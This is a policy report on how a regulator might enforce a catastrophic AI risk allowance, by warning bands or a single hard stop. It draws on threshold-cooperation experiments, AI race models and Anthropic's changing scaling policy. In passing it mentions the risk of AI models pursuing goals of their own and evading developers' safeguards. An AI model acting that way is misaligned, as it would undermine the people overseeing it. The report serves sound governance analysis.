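# Warning bands or a single hard stop as an AI risk allowance runs out

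## What a risk allowance is and what can happen as it runs out

A catastrophic risk allowance is a fixed total of risk that AI development may use up over a stated period. A regulator, for example, decides in advance how large a chance of catastrophe society will accept, and each new AI system uses up part of it. Once the total is reached, development that adds risk has to stop until the period ends. A regulator can enforce this limit in two ways. A hard stop leaves developers alone until the total is reached, then forbids any development that adds risk. Warning bands slow, check and restrict development in steps before the total is reached.

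The systems at issue are frontier models. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use the British government's definition, under which frontier models are general-purpose AI that can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models in existence. Because that standard rises as the technology improves, the examples they gave in 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, would no longer qualify. They also note that the risk could come largely from a small number of decisions by a few companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. An allowance depends on such decisions being few, because a regulator can only deduct for events that are few enough to count.

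The word "catastrophic" is less settled. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define it as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for far worse things, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. Many governments would probably accept a 1 percent chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack but not a 1 percent chance of global collapse. Whoever writes an allowance has to choose one kind of event and keep to it, because adding the chances of both kinds together doesn't give a useful total.

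Most safety limits in other industries are rates. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A rate doesn't run out, so airlines can double their flying, and with it the total risk, without breaking the rule. An allowance works like a sum of money, so a release that uses 0.05 percent leaves less for the next release, whoever makes it.

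Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose something close to a risk allowance in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They want each developer to start from a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, preferably stated as a probability times a severity per unit of time. They think regulators should, in principle, set this level. Developers would treat the tolerance as a budget, which they divide among different capabilities and "spend" as they build models. For example, a company that cares most about coding might set aside a larger part of its budget for the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

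To apply the budget day to day, Campos and colleagues use two kinds of measurement together. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for example through a model's score on a test of some harmful skill, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The risk tolerance and the model's score together determine the minimum level of safeguard. In their example, which they label fictional, a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Its developer would then have to maintain "security level 3", a grade on a scale of protection against theft of the model, to keep the annual risk of economic damage on the order of $500 million below 1 percent. A developer that can't reach the required level must pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues concede that such links between scores, safeguards and risk are hard to establish with current methods.

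Their budget still differs from an allowance in the sense used here, because it renews every year and a developer divides it among capabilities, whereas an allowance shrinks with each release across an industry. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use "risk budget" even more narrowly, to mean a cap on the present risk of one deployed system, split among its data, hardware and model. If that system's risk rises above the cap and its operators bring it back down, they have the whole budget again, but the used part of an allowance is never restored.

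### How the risks add up

Suppose that developers release twenty models in the period, and that each has a 0.05 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding the risks gives 20 × 0.05 = 1.00 percent. Each release has a 0.9995 probability of causing no catastrophe, so the exact chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9995^20, or about 0.995 percent. Addition gives a slightly higher figure because it counts twice the cases in which two releases both cause a catastrophe. For risks this small, the difference is trivial next to the error in any estimate of AI risk, so a regulator can just add. Addition doesn't work for large risks. Twenty releases at 5 percent each sum to 100 percent, but the true figure is about 64 percent.

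The exact formula assumes that the releases fail independently. If several models share a flaw and tend to fail together, the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower than the formula gives, so the plain sum overestimates the risk, which is the safer error. The sum underestimates the risk when models are dangerous in combination but assessors looked at each one alone. How to combine AI risks is an open question. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found little work on whether older methods of aggregation carry over to AI, and they point to interactions between risks and to harms that seem to share no unit, such as economic loss and the erosion of trust. Restricting an allowance to one kind of event avoids the problem of units but not the problem of interactions.

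The total counts the risk taken, whether or not harm follows, so it doesn't go down when a release turns out to be harmless. If developers use up an entire 1 percent allowance, there is a 99 percent chance that no harm occurs, and the period then looks as safe as one in which nobody took any risk. Experience therefore can't confirm the count until harm has happened, and before then a developer who wants more room can point to a clean record.

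### The running example

The examples all use the same invented numbers. The allowance is a 1 percent probability, divided into 100 points of 0.01 percentage points each. A careful release uses 5 points, and a rushed release, with shortened testing, uses 8. These figures include the risk that arises during training, before the release. Four developers draw on one shared allowance, rather than separate allowances of 25 points each, and together they make one release a month. The 1 percent figure keeps the arithmetic simple and is not a recommendation.

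The running total is the current estimate of how much of the allowance developers have used. A trigger is the running total at which a rule begins to apply. If every release is careful, the running total reaches 100 points after twenty months.

The hard stop has a single trigger, a running total of 100 points. Below that total, developers choose when to release and how to test. Once the total reaches 100, none of the four may make another release for the rest of the period.

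Warning bands are ranges of the running total below the limit, each with its own restrictions. For instance, the rule might allow only one release every two months once the total reaches 60 points, and also require an outside check of each model's tests once it reaches 80. Releases end at 100 points, as they do under the hard stop.

The 60 and the 80 are placeholders. With these bands and careful releases throughout, developers still make twenty releases, but the last comes after twenty-eight months instead of twenty. In this simple case, the bands add eight months in which to improve safeguards or find out that the estimates were wrong.

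Stacked limits like these are common in other fields. Koessler and colleagues describe a pattern in which risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and below it operators must keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The pattern goes back to a British workplace safety law of 1974. However, the pattern sorts activities by their current risk, while the bands here respond to how much risk everyone has already taken.

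The developers can see the running total, although so far they have behaved as if they couldn't. At 80 points, each of them knows that only four careful releases remain for the whole industry. A developer that expects its rivals to make those releases has a motive to rush its own release out before the trigger. It can save time by cutting tests, which raises the charge from 5 points to 8. The table shows what happens to the total under a hard stop.

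| What the developers do | Releases made | Final total | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases careful | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Careful up to 80 points, then rushed, one at a time | 19 | 104 | 4 |
| Careful up to 80 points, then four rushed at once | 20 | 112 | 12 |
| All releases rushed | 13 | 104 | 4 |

Overshoot is the amount by which the risk taken exceeds the allowance. The 4-point overshoot occurs because the rule does not yet apply at 96, so one more rushed release is permitted and raises the total to 104. The 12-point overshoot requires a response lag, the time between the running total crossing a trigger and the restriction taking effect. If all four developers release in the same month, before anyone has updated the count, the stop takes effect only after the total has exceeded the allowance. Developers who rush from the start also take slightly more risk than careful ones and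 end up with thirteen models instead of twenty.

Bands might prevent this rush by slowing everyone down well before 100 points. They might also just make the rush happen earlier, as people hurry to act before a known trigger at 60 points.

### What companies use in place of an allowance

No government or company runs such an allowance today. The nearest practice is probably at Anthropic. In the notes to the February revision of its policy, Anthropic (2026) promised regular Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Those reports cover one company, and they weigh the risks of its models against the benefits, whereas an allowance would subtract the risks from a fixed total. Evidence on how developers behave near a limit therefore has to come from the slowdowns of AI companies in 2026, models of AI races, and fields such as fishing and banking that have had known limits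 for longer.

Companies do have capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be, while a capability threshold describes something a model can do that developers treat as a sign of danger. One of Anthropic's, for example, is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Nine of the twelve company policies that the research organisation METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contain such thresholds. A model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards, and Anthropic at one time promised to pause if it couldn't provide them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Unlike a running total, a capability threshold carries nothing over from one model to the next. Developers compare each model with the same threshold,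 so the twentieth model to fall just short of it passes as easily as the first did, and nobody adds up the risk from all twenty.

Measuring marginal risk makes this worse. Many developers ask how much danger a new model adds compared with a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline keeps moving, risk across the whole industry can climb undetected. In the example above, every careful release carries the same 5 points, so a developer who compares each model with the last one finds no increase, even though the running total climbs by 5 points each time. This is probably the best argument for keeping a running total.

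Keeping a risk allowance would require some agreement on what to count and how much is too much, and in 2026 there was little of either. In January, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) called it a persistent challenge that there were no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. In July, Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three leading companies. Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm and OpenAI's on what the model can do, so the same model can cross one and not the other. Anthropic had dropped its cyber category. For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too limited to support any number. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observed that the European Union's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, although there is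 no consensus on what that is.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates were still so unreliable. They also warned that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A risk allowance goes against their advice because every decision under it depends on a risk estimate.

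The errors could be large. Cybercrime already exists and can be surveyed, yet the estimate that Anterola and colleagues rely on is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Estimates for catastrophes that have never happened are unlikely to be more precise. Suppose a careful release in the running example actually uses 10 points rather than the 5 recorded. The true allowance is then gone after ten releases, but the running total is only 50, so neither the first band at 60 nor the hard stop at 100 has taken effect.

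## What a single hard stop can and cannot do

A hard stop is easy to write down, and the one in the running example takes one sentence. It is also easy to check, because any release after the total reaches 100 points breaks the rule, however carefully the developer tested the model. Under warning bands, an outsider who sees a release at 85 points has to find out whether an outside check took place and whether it was any good.

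A single hard stop also leaves less to bargain over, because the regulator has to defend only one number. Even the simple bands in the example involve two triggers, a minimum gap between releases, and a standard for outside checks. Developers can lobby on each of these separately, and a concession on any of them looks minor, whereas everyone can see when the regulator moves a single limit from 100 to 120.

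A single limit may also help rivals to trust each other. Each of the four developers might accept a stop if it were sure that the others would stop too. All four can recognise "no releases after 100" without discussion, which makes it what game theorists call a focal point, whereas "one release every two months" would require them to agree whose turn it is. A hard stop also doesn't slow releases before the limit is reached, so the public gets all twenty models in twenty months rather than twenty-eight.

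Some people want a halt now rather than a limit later. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, proposed an international agreement to forestall superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model and verify the cap by tracking AI chips. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, approaching it more slowly only delays the disaster. In this report's terms, they think the allowance is already spent. Their limit is also clearer than a risk allowance could be, because inspectors can count chips, whereas a running total of risk is an estimate that developers can dispute.

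Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI development to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This would be a kind of hard stop, but only Anthropic could tell when its condition had been met.

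### Experiments with a known danger point

The best evidence that a sharp limit helps people cooperate comes from a laboratory game about climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each to a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost about €15. With a threshold of 150 chips, the group could avoid this loss if each student contributed 15, at a cost of €6 each. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

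Half of the groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150. The others knew only that it lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel on a screen set it after they had contributed. Of the twenty groups that knew the threshold, eighteen avoided the loss. Of the twenty that didn't, sixteen were certain to suffer it, and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of suffering it and all did. The average pool was over 150 chips with a known threshold and under 80 without one. The students who didn't know the threshold had proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average, but roughly four in five of them gave less than they had pledged.

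The collapse follows from what one more chip is worth to its buyer. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the pool holds 149, the next chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the next chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. Someone who cares only about their own money won't buy it, even though it is worth €2 to the group.

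The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty should stop a student from buying expensive chips. A student should keep buying them as long as €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, is at least €1, which holds for ranges up to about 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with ten groups for each of five ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

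| Where the threshold could lie | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it completes the pool | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

In the range from 145 to 155, the other six groups each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Widening the range by five chips at either end was enough to stop cooperation. The results in the top and bottom rows match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions rather than a replication.

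Both experiments gave the students a single decision. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a similar game over ten rounds with 240 people in groups of six. Some groups knew from the start that they needed $120. Others began with a range from $0 to $240, and for some of those groups the experimenters unexpectedly narrowed the range at half-time to between $108 and $132. Measured against $120, nine in ten groups succeeded with a known threshold, three in ten with the wide range throughout, and seven in ten with the late narrowing. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between the last two results isn't statistically significant. Better information late in the game seems to help, but less reliably than knowing the limit from the start.

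This literature offers slight evidence that an earlier marker can also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups had to reach an intermediate threshold halfway through. Contributions peaked at the halfway point, dropped sharply and then rose again. The groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target.

### Why an AI limit is different

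A published limit of 100 points resembles the known threshold in these games, which is a good reason to publish it, but crossing the limit does not automatically cause a sudden loss. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett explains that when countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies, "nature herself enforces" their agreement to avoid it. In the laboratory, a computer took the €15. By contrast, a release that takes the running total from 100 to 105 points raises the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 1.05 percent, the same increase as from each careful release before it. The regulator therefore has to use bans and penalties to impose a sharp consequence at the limit.

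Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about the climate. They think countries need to punish each other when uncertainty is too great for fear of the threshold to deter anyone, and they point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

If developers suspect that a regulator would let the total run to 120 or 150 before acting, they are in much the same position as the students who faced a range. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these games could waive the loss, and the cut-off of 15.8 chips depends on the prices that Barrett and Dannenberg chose. But if it is right, a limit of 100 written into law is sharp only if developers believe it will hold.

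The games also left out competition. No student earned more by getting ahead of another, but a developer that releases first can win customers from its rivals. A known trigger might therefore lead developers to rush their releases, as well as help them coordinate a stop.

### When the stop arrives

Suppose the period in the running example lasts five years and the allowance runs out after twenty months of careful releases. The regulator then has to refuse every release for the next forty months. The four developers faced no restriction at 95 points, but now they all have staff, chips and half-finished models that they can't use to make a new product, and the whole cost falls on them in the same month. The stop looks less meaningful because in all likelihood no catastrophe has happened, and because response lag may already have carried the total past the limit.

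The regulator can end the complaints by allowing one more release. That raises the estimated chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, which nobody will notice, while the benefits are immediate and visible. The same reasoning applies to the next request. After ten such waivers the total is 1.5 percent, though nobody ever decided that level was acceptable. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a rule worth announcing later stops being attractive to the person who has to carry it out. Developers can foresee this, and one that expects a waiver has little reason to prepare for a stop.

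The regulator can also put off the stop without openly waiving it. Suppose the total stands at 95 and the next release should add 5 points. If the assessor records 4, the total is 99 and the developers can make one more release. With a hard stop, all the pressure falls on the last few points, because a single point determines whether the industry carries on as before or stops releasing.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

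Anthropic's old promise to pause if it couldn't provide the required safeguards is probably the closest an AI company has come to adopting a hard stop. Anthropic made the promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

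According to GovAI, even the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, it would also press the American government to regulate.

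Anthropic carried out one step of the policy in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3, a set of safeguards aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. To comply, it developed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic considers this a success and found the burden reasonable. That month it also narrowed the security part of ASL-3 so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason was that the threats in question didn't depend much on such insiders.

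One threshold concerned a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Crossing it would have obliged the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped both that threshold and the promise to pause. The timing is consistent with Anthropic changing the policy because it foresaw a burdensome obligation, but doesn't prove it, since work on such a large rewrite had presumably begun long before.

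Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. American politics had turned towards growth and competition. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels were beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited a RAND report's judgement that defence against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have redefined the higher levels to make them easy to meet, but thought that this would go against the purpose of the policy.

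Anthropic had hoped that each threshold would serve as a focal point, prompting other companies and governments to act together. Because it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had only a weak case to put to them. A running total of 100 points would look more precise, but assessors would calculate it from the same kind of ambiguous evidence.

The main reason, though, was competition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay only under certain conditions, which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow,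 it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, it will delay as needed to match them.

These conditions don't cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, although it says it would strongly consider pausing even where the policy doesn't require it. Besides its Risk Reports, it publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments.

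GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were at first rather negative about the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously. They later viewed the change more favourably because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The stop can't have done much to reassure rivals if informed outsiders doubted it while it was still in force.

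Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, expected it to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily get the impression it was binding itself "to the mast".

The new policy was tested in November 2026, when Anthropic said in a filing with the American securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated research, judging by what it expects from future models (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Outside reviewers had also found earlier models hard to judge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's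 mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Under the current policy, meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic did postpone its next model by six weeks at the end of November (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but it chose the length of the delay itself.

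### Whether the cliff or the competition was to blame

Anthropic blames competition for narrowing its commitment to stop, and its current policy gives this explanation some support. The company still promises to delay when its rivals are far behind or equally careful. If the only problem had been that a stop is abrupt, it would have had no reason to keep one for those cases. But the promise does little to restrict the company if those cases are rare.

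There is also evidence against a single hard stop. Anthropic carried out the step it could afford, then withdrew the promise before a more expensive step was required. GovAI reports a further justification for the rewrite. Reaching a higher threshold could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Competition strengthens that incentive, but a company with no rivals would still have it because it would lose revenue during a pause.

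Anthropic's old policy was gradual rather than a pure hard stop. Its levels became stricter as models improved, with a pause in reserve at each one. Anthropic still gave up the upper part of it, so supporters of warning bands can't assume that a more gradual policy would have survived the same pressures.

I suspect competition mattered more, but one company's history can't settle it. Anthropic wrote the rule, judged whether its own models had triggered it, and had the power to rewrite it. It never paused under the policy's terms, so nobody learned how much a pause would have hurt it. Separating the two explanations would require observing either a stop that bound every developer or a single company's promise of gradual restrictions not backed by a pause. The history does show that a developer can withdraw its own stop before the trigger arrives, openly and within its own rules, and carry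 on with some loss of trust.

A regulator's hard stop would remove part of the problem because, in the running example, it binds all four developers at once and none of them can rewrite it. But the burden still falls in one month, and the developers might be even more united in pressing for a waiver. Rivals are glad to see a stop enforced when it binds only one company, but all four developers gain if the regulator lifts a shared stop for everyone. Each still has a reason to report another's secret release, so a regulator's hard stop is probably better protected against cheating by one developer than against a waiver for the whole industry.

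The government would also hear Anthropic's argument applied to countries. If American developers stop and foreign ones don't, the foreign ones determine how fast AI advances. An agreement that includes both the United States and China addresses this problem, but a national allowance does not.

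## Working out whether developers will rush

Whether developers hurry to release models before a known trigger depends largely on how the regulator writes the rule. Developers benefit from rushing when they share one allowance, the rule exempts models released before the trigger, and releasing after the trigger would be worse for them than hurrying.

Sharing an allowance gives developers a reason to rush because a rival can use up the points they were counting on. Exempting models already on the market adds to the pressure by making an early release much more valuable than a late one. Under the hard stop in the running example, a model released at 95 points can earn money for the remaining forty months of the five-year period, while an equally good model finished a month too late earns nothing. If the stop also took older models off the market, releasing early would gain a developer only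 a few weeks of sales.

Hurrying weakens the product and makes an embarrassing failure more likely. Suppose that a model earns 1 unit a month and that hurrying costs the developer 3 units in all. The developer will hurry to avoid a hard stop that shuts the model out for forty months, which would cost 40, but not to avoid a warning band that delays it by two months, which would cost 2. But if all four developers have a model ready and the band allows one release every two months, the last in the queue waits six months and loses 6, so a long enough queue can cause a rush even under a mild band.

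### Two developers and ten points

Suppose that ten points remain and two developers each have a model ready. The regulator refuses any release that doesn't fit into the points left. This is stricter than the rule in the running example, which allows any release while the total is below 100. (Under the looser rule, the same contest begins at 95 points, when only one more release can go ahead.)

A careful release uses 5 points of the 10-point allowance, so two fit. A rushed release uses 8, which leaves too little for the other developer to release a model. If both rush, the regulator picks at random which one can release. As illustrative payoffs, a model is worth 10 to its developer if the rival's is also on sale, and 12 after the cost of hurrying if it has no rival. A developer that can't release gets 0, so if both rush, each can expect 6, the average of 12 and 0.

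| One developer's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 |
| Rushed | 12 | 6 |

If its rival is careful, a developer gets 12 by rushing instead of 10. If its rival rushes, it gets 6 by rushing instead of 0. A developer therefore does better by rushing, whatever it expects its rival to do. The rival reasons the same way, so both rush and get 6 each when they could have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public gets one poorly tested model that uses 8 points of the allowance, instead of two well-tested models that use 10 in total. The total stays within the allowance if the figure of 8 is right, but a developer that cuts its tests also gives the assessor less evidence to work from.

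The result also holds with four developers and twenty points, which is enough for four careful releases or two rushed ones. Each developer still does better by rushing, however many of the others rush. The harm is more spread out, because after one developer rushes, two of the other three can still make careful releases.

The result depends on valuing a rushed release at 12. If customers would soon switch to a better product, it might be worth only 8. A developer should then do whatever it is sure its rival will do, because care is worth 10 against a careful rival and nothing against one that rushes, while rushing is worth 8 against a careful rival and an even chance of 8, or 4 on average, against one that rushes. If q is the probability that the rival rushes, care is worth 10(1 − q) and rushing is worth 8(1 − q) + 4q. The two are equal when q is one third, so a developer rushes if it thinks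 the probability is higher than that.

AI executives' public statements fit this second version better. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that an agreement to pause would be very hard to enforce. An executive risks little by saying this while nobody is offering one.

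### Giving each developer its own allowance

If each of the two developers instead has its own 5 points, that is enough for a careful release but not a rushed one. Neither can use the other's points, so a developer that spends another month on testing can still release when it finishes. Both therefore release carefully, and each gets 10.

Separate allowances also discourage rushing earlier in the period. A developer with 25 points can make five careful releases, but only four releases in total if it rushes one. With 10 points left, rushing one release cuts the total from two to one, so each point matters more as the balance falls. Under a shared allowance, the 3 extra points that a rushed release uses come out of a pool that four developers use. Unless the regulator charges for those points, the developer that rushed bears less than one of them on average.

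The regulator still has to refuse releases that exceed a developer's remaining balance. If it allowed any release by a developer with a positive balance, a developer with 5 points left could rush its last model and use the extra 3 points without penalty. If all four did so, the total would reach 112, as high as in the worst rush under the shared allowance.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal for separate limits from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group suggests capping the existential risk that each company may incur, for example at 1 percent a month as judged by outside assessors. One company's recklessness then can't use up another's cap. But unused risk doesn't carry over, so a company that holds back this month gains nothing next month. A cap of 1 percent a month per company is also far looser than the limit in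 the running example, where 1 percent has to last the whole industry for the whole period. A single company that stayed at the monthly cap for a year would run a risk of about 11 percent.

Points that expire at the end of a period raise a similar problem, since a developer with points to spare has no reason to save them. Letting developers trade points might help. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes risk-weighted permits for AI developers, modelled on the European Union's carbon market, where companies that cut emissions cheaply can sell their surplus permits. A developer that can sell 3 points has a reason not to waste them on a rush. The buyer will presumably use them, though, so trading encourages developers to get more models out of the same allowance but doesn't reduce the risk they take.

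Separate allowances stop developers from competing for points, but they still compete for customers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental game that has only this second kind of competition. In each round, safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5, and the unsafe choice earns more in that round whatever the rival does. The race lasts nine rounds on average. The only deterrent is that a company's unsafe choices add to its own risk of losing everything it has earned. The company bears all the consequences of its own recklessness, as it would under a separate allowance, but it may still decide that the lead is worth the risk.

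### When rivals can see each other stop

None of the recent economic models of AI races includes an allowance or a known trigger. Economists have used these models to study how far companies go when only the fear of disaster restrains them, so any conclusions about a trigger are inferences.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that improve their technology at the same fixed speed. Either can stop at any time but cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development carries a hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, that depends on how advanced the leading firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the hazard ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

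At each moment, a firm weighs how fast further progress would raise its profits against the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if it knew its rival was standing still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it, no longer fear falling behind, and stop too.

Competition still makes the firms accept much more danger. In one of the paper's examples, progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 even if its market share stays the same. Without a contest for market share, both firms would stop when the hazard reached 0.3. A contest of strength 1 adds 0.5 when the two firms are level, so they continue until the hazard reaches 0.8. Extending the same formula to four level firms gives 1.05, because each has three quarters of the market to win from others instead of half.

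These firms restrain themselves because a stop is visible and permanent. A regulator can create similar conditions by publishing each release and each refusal, and by making it hard to resume after a stop. But if the trigger comes before the firms would stop on their own, each will still want to go further, and only enforcement will hold them back.

Late news can prevent this outcome, because a firm that stops first falls behind while its unaware rival carries on. If the average delay is long enough, the model has an equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm gains by changing alone) in which both race until there is a disaster. It also has equilibria in which they stop. If the delay is short enough, both firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so they go somewhat too far. The excess shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

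Doubts about the rival do more harm. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that the other firm is "crazy" and will never stop. Faster news then makes it safer to stop first, because a sane rival will soon follow, but it also makes it more attractive to wait and see whether the rival has stopped. In their numerical example, with a chance of about 8 percent that the rival is sane, two sane firms may either both stop at once or race if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. Between roughly 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting is so tempting that they always race. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. If developers distrust each other enough, a regulator that updates the running total more often might therefore encourage racing at first, and discourage it only once the updates are frequent enough.

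### When a rival can race in secret

A firm that has stopped for good can't retaliate. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down, pause and resume. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no hazard unless a firm gets ahead of this safety level, and beyond it the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap grows. The firms can either race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing in step with safety.

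Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety improves at half of top speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains 0.5 in profit growth, which is half of top speed times the difference between 2 and 1. When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is worth the risk even for the two firms jointly, and permanent pacing breaks down. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 1, which is half of top speed times 2. When the hazard is above 1, a firm does better by slowing down, at least for a while, even if its rival races. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

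Two firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other breaks away. This works only if a firm soon finds out that its rival has broken away, but AI companies often have better models in-house than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that breaks the slowdown can race unnoticed until the lag is over. If safety improves at half of top speed, a six-month lag gives that firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which the rival can never close because both firms then race at top speed.

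The table applies their formula to the same example, with a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. The values are relative to a firm's starting profits, and the lags are in the model's own units of time.

| Lag before the rival notices | Value of breaking the slowdown | Value of keeping to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

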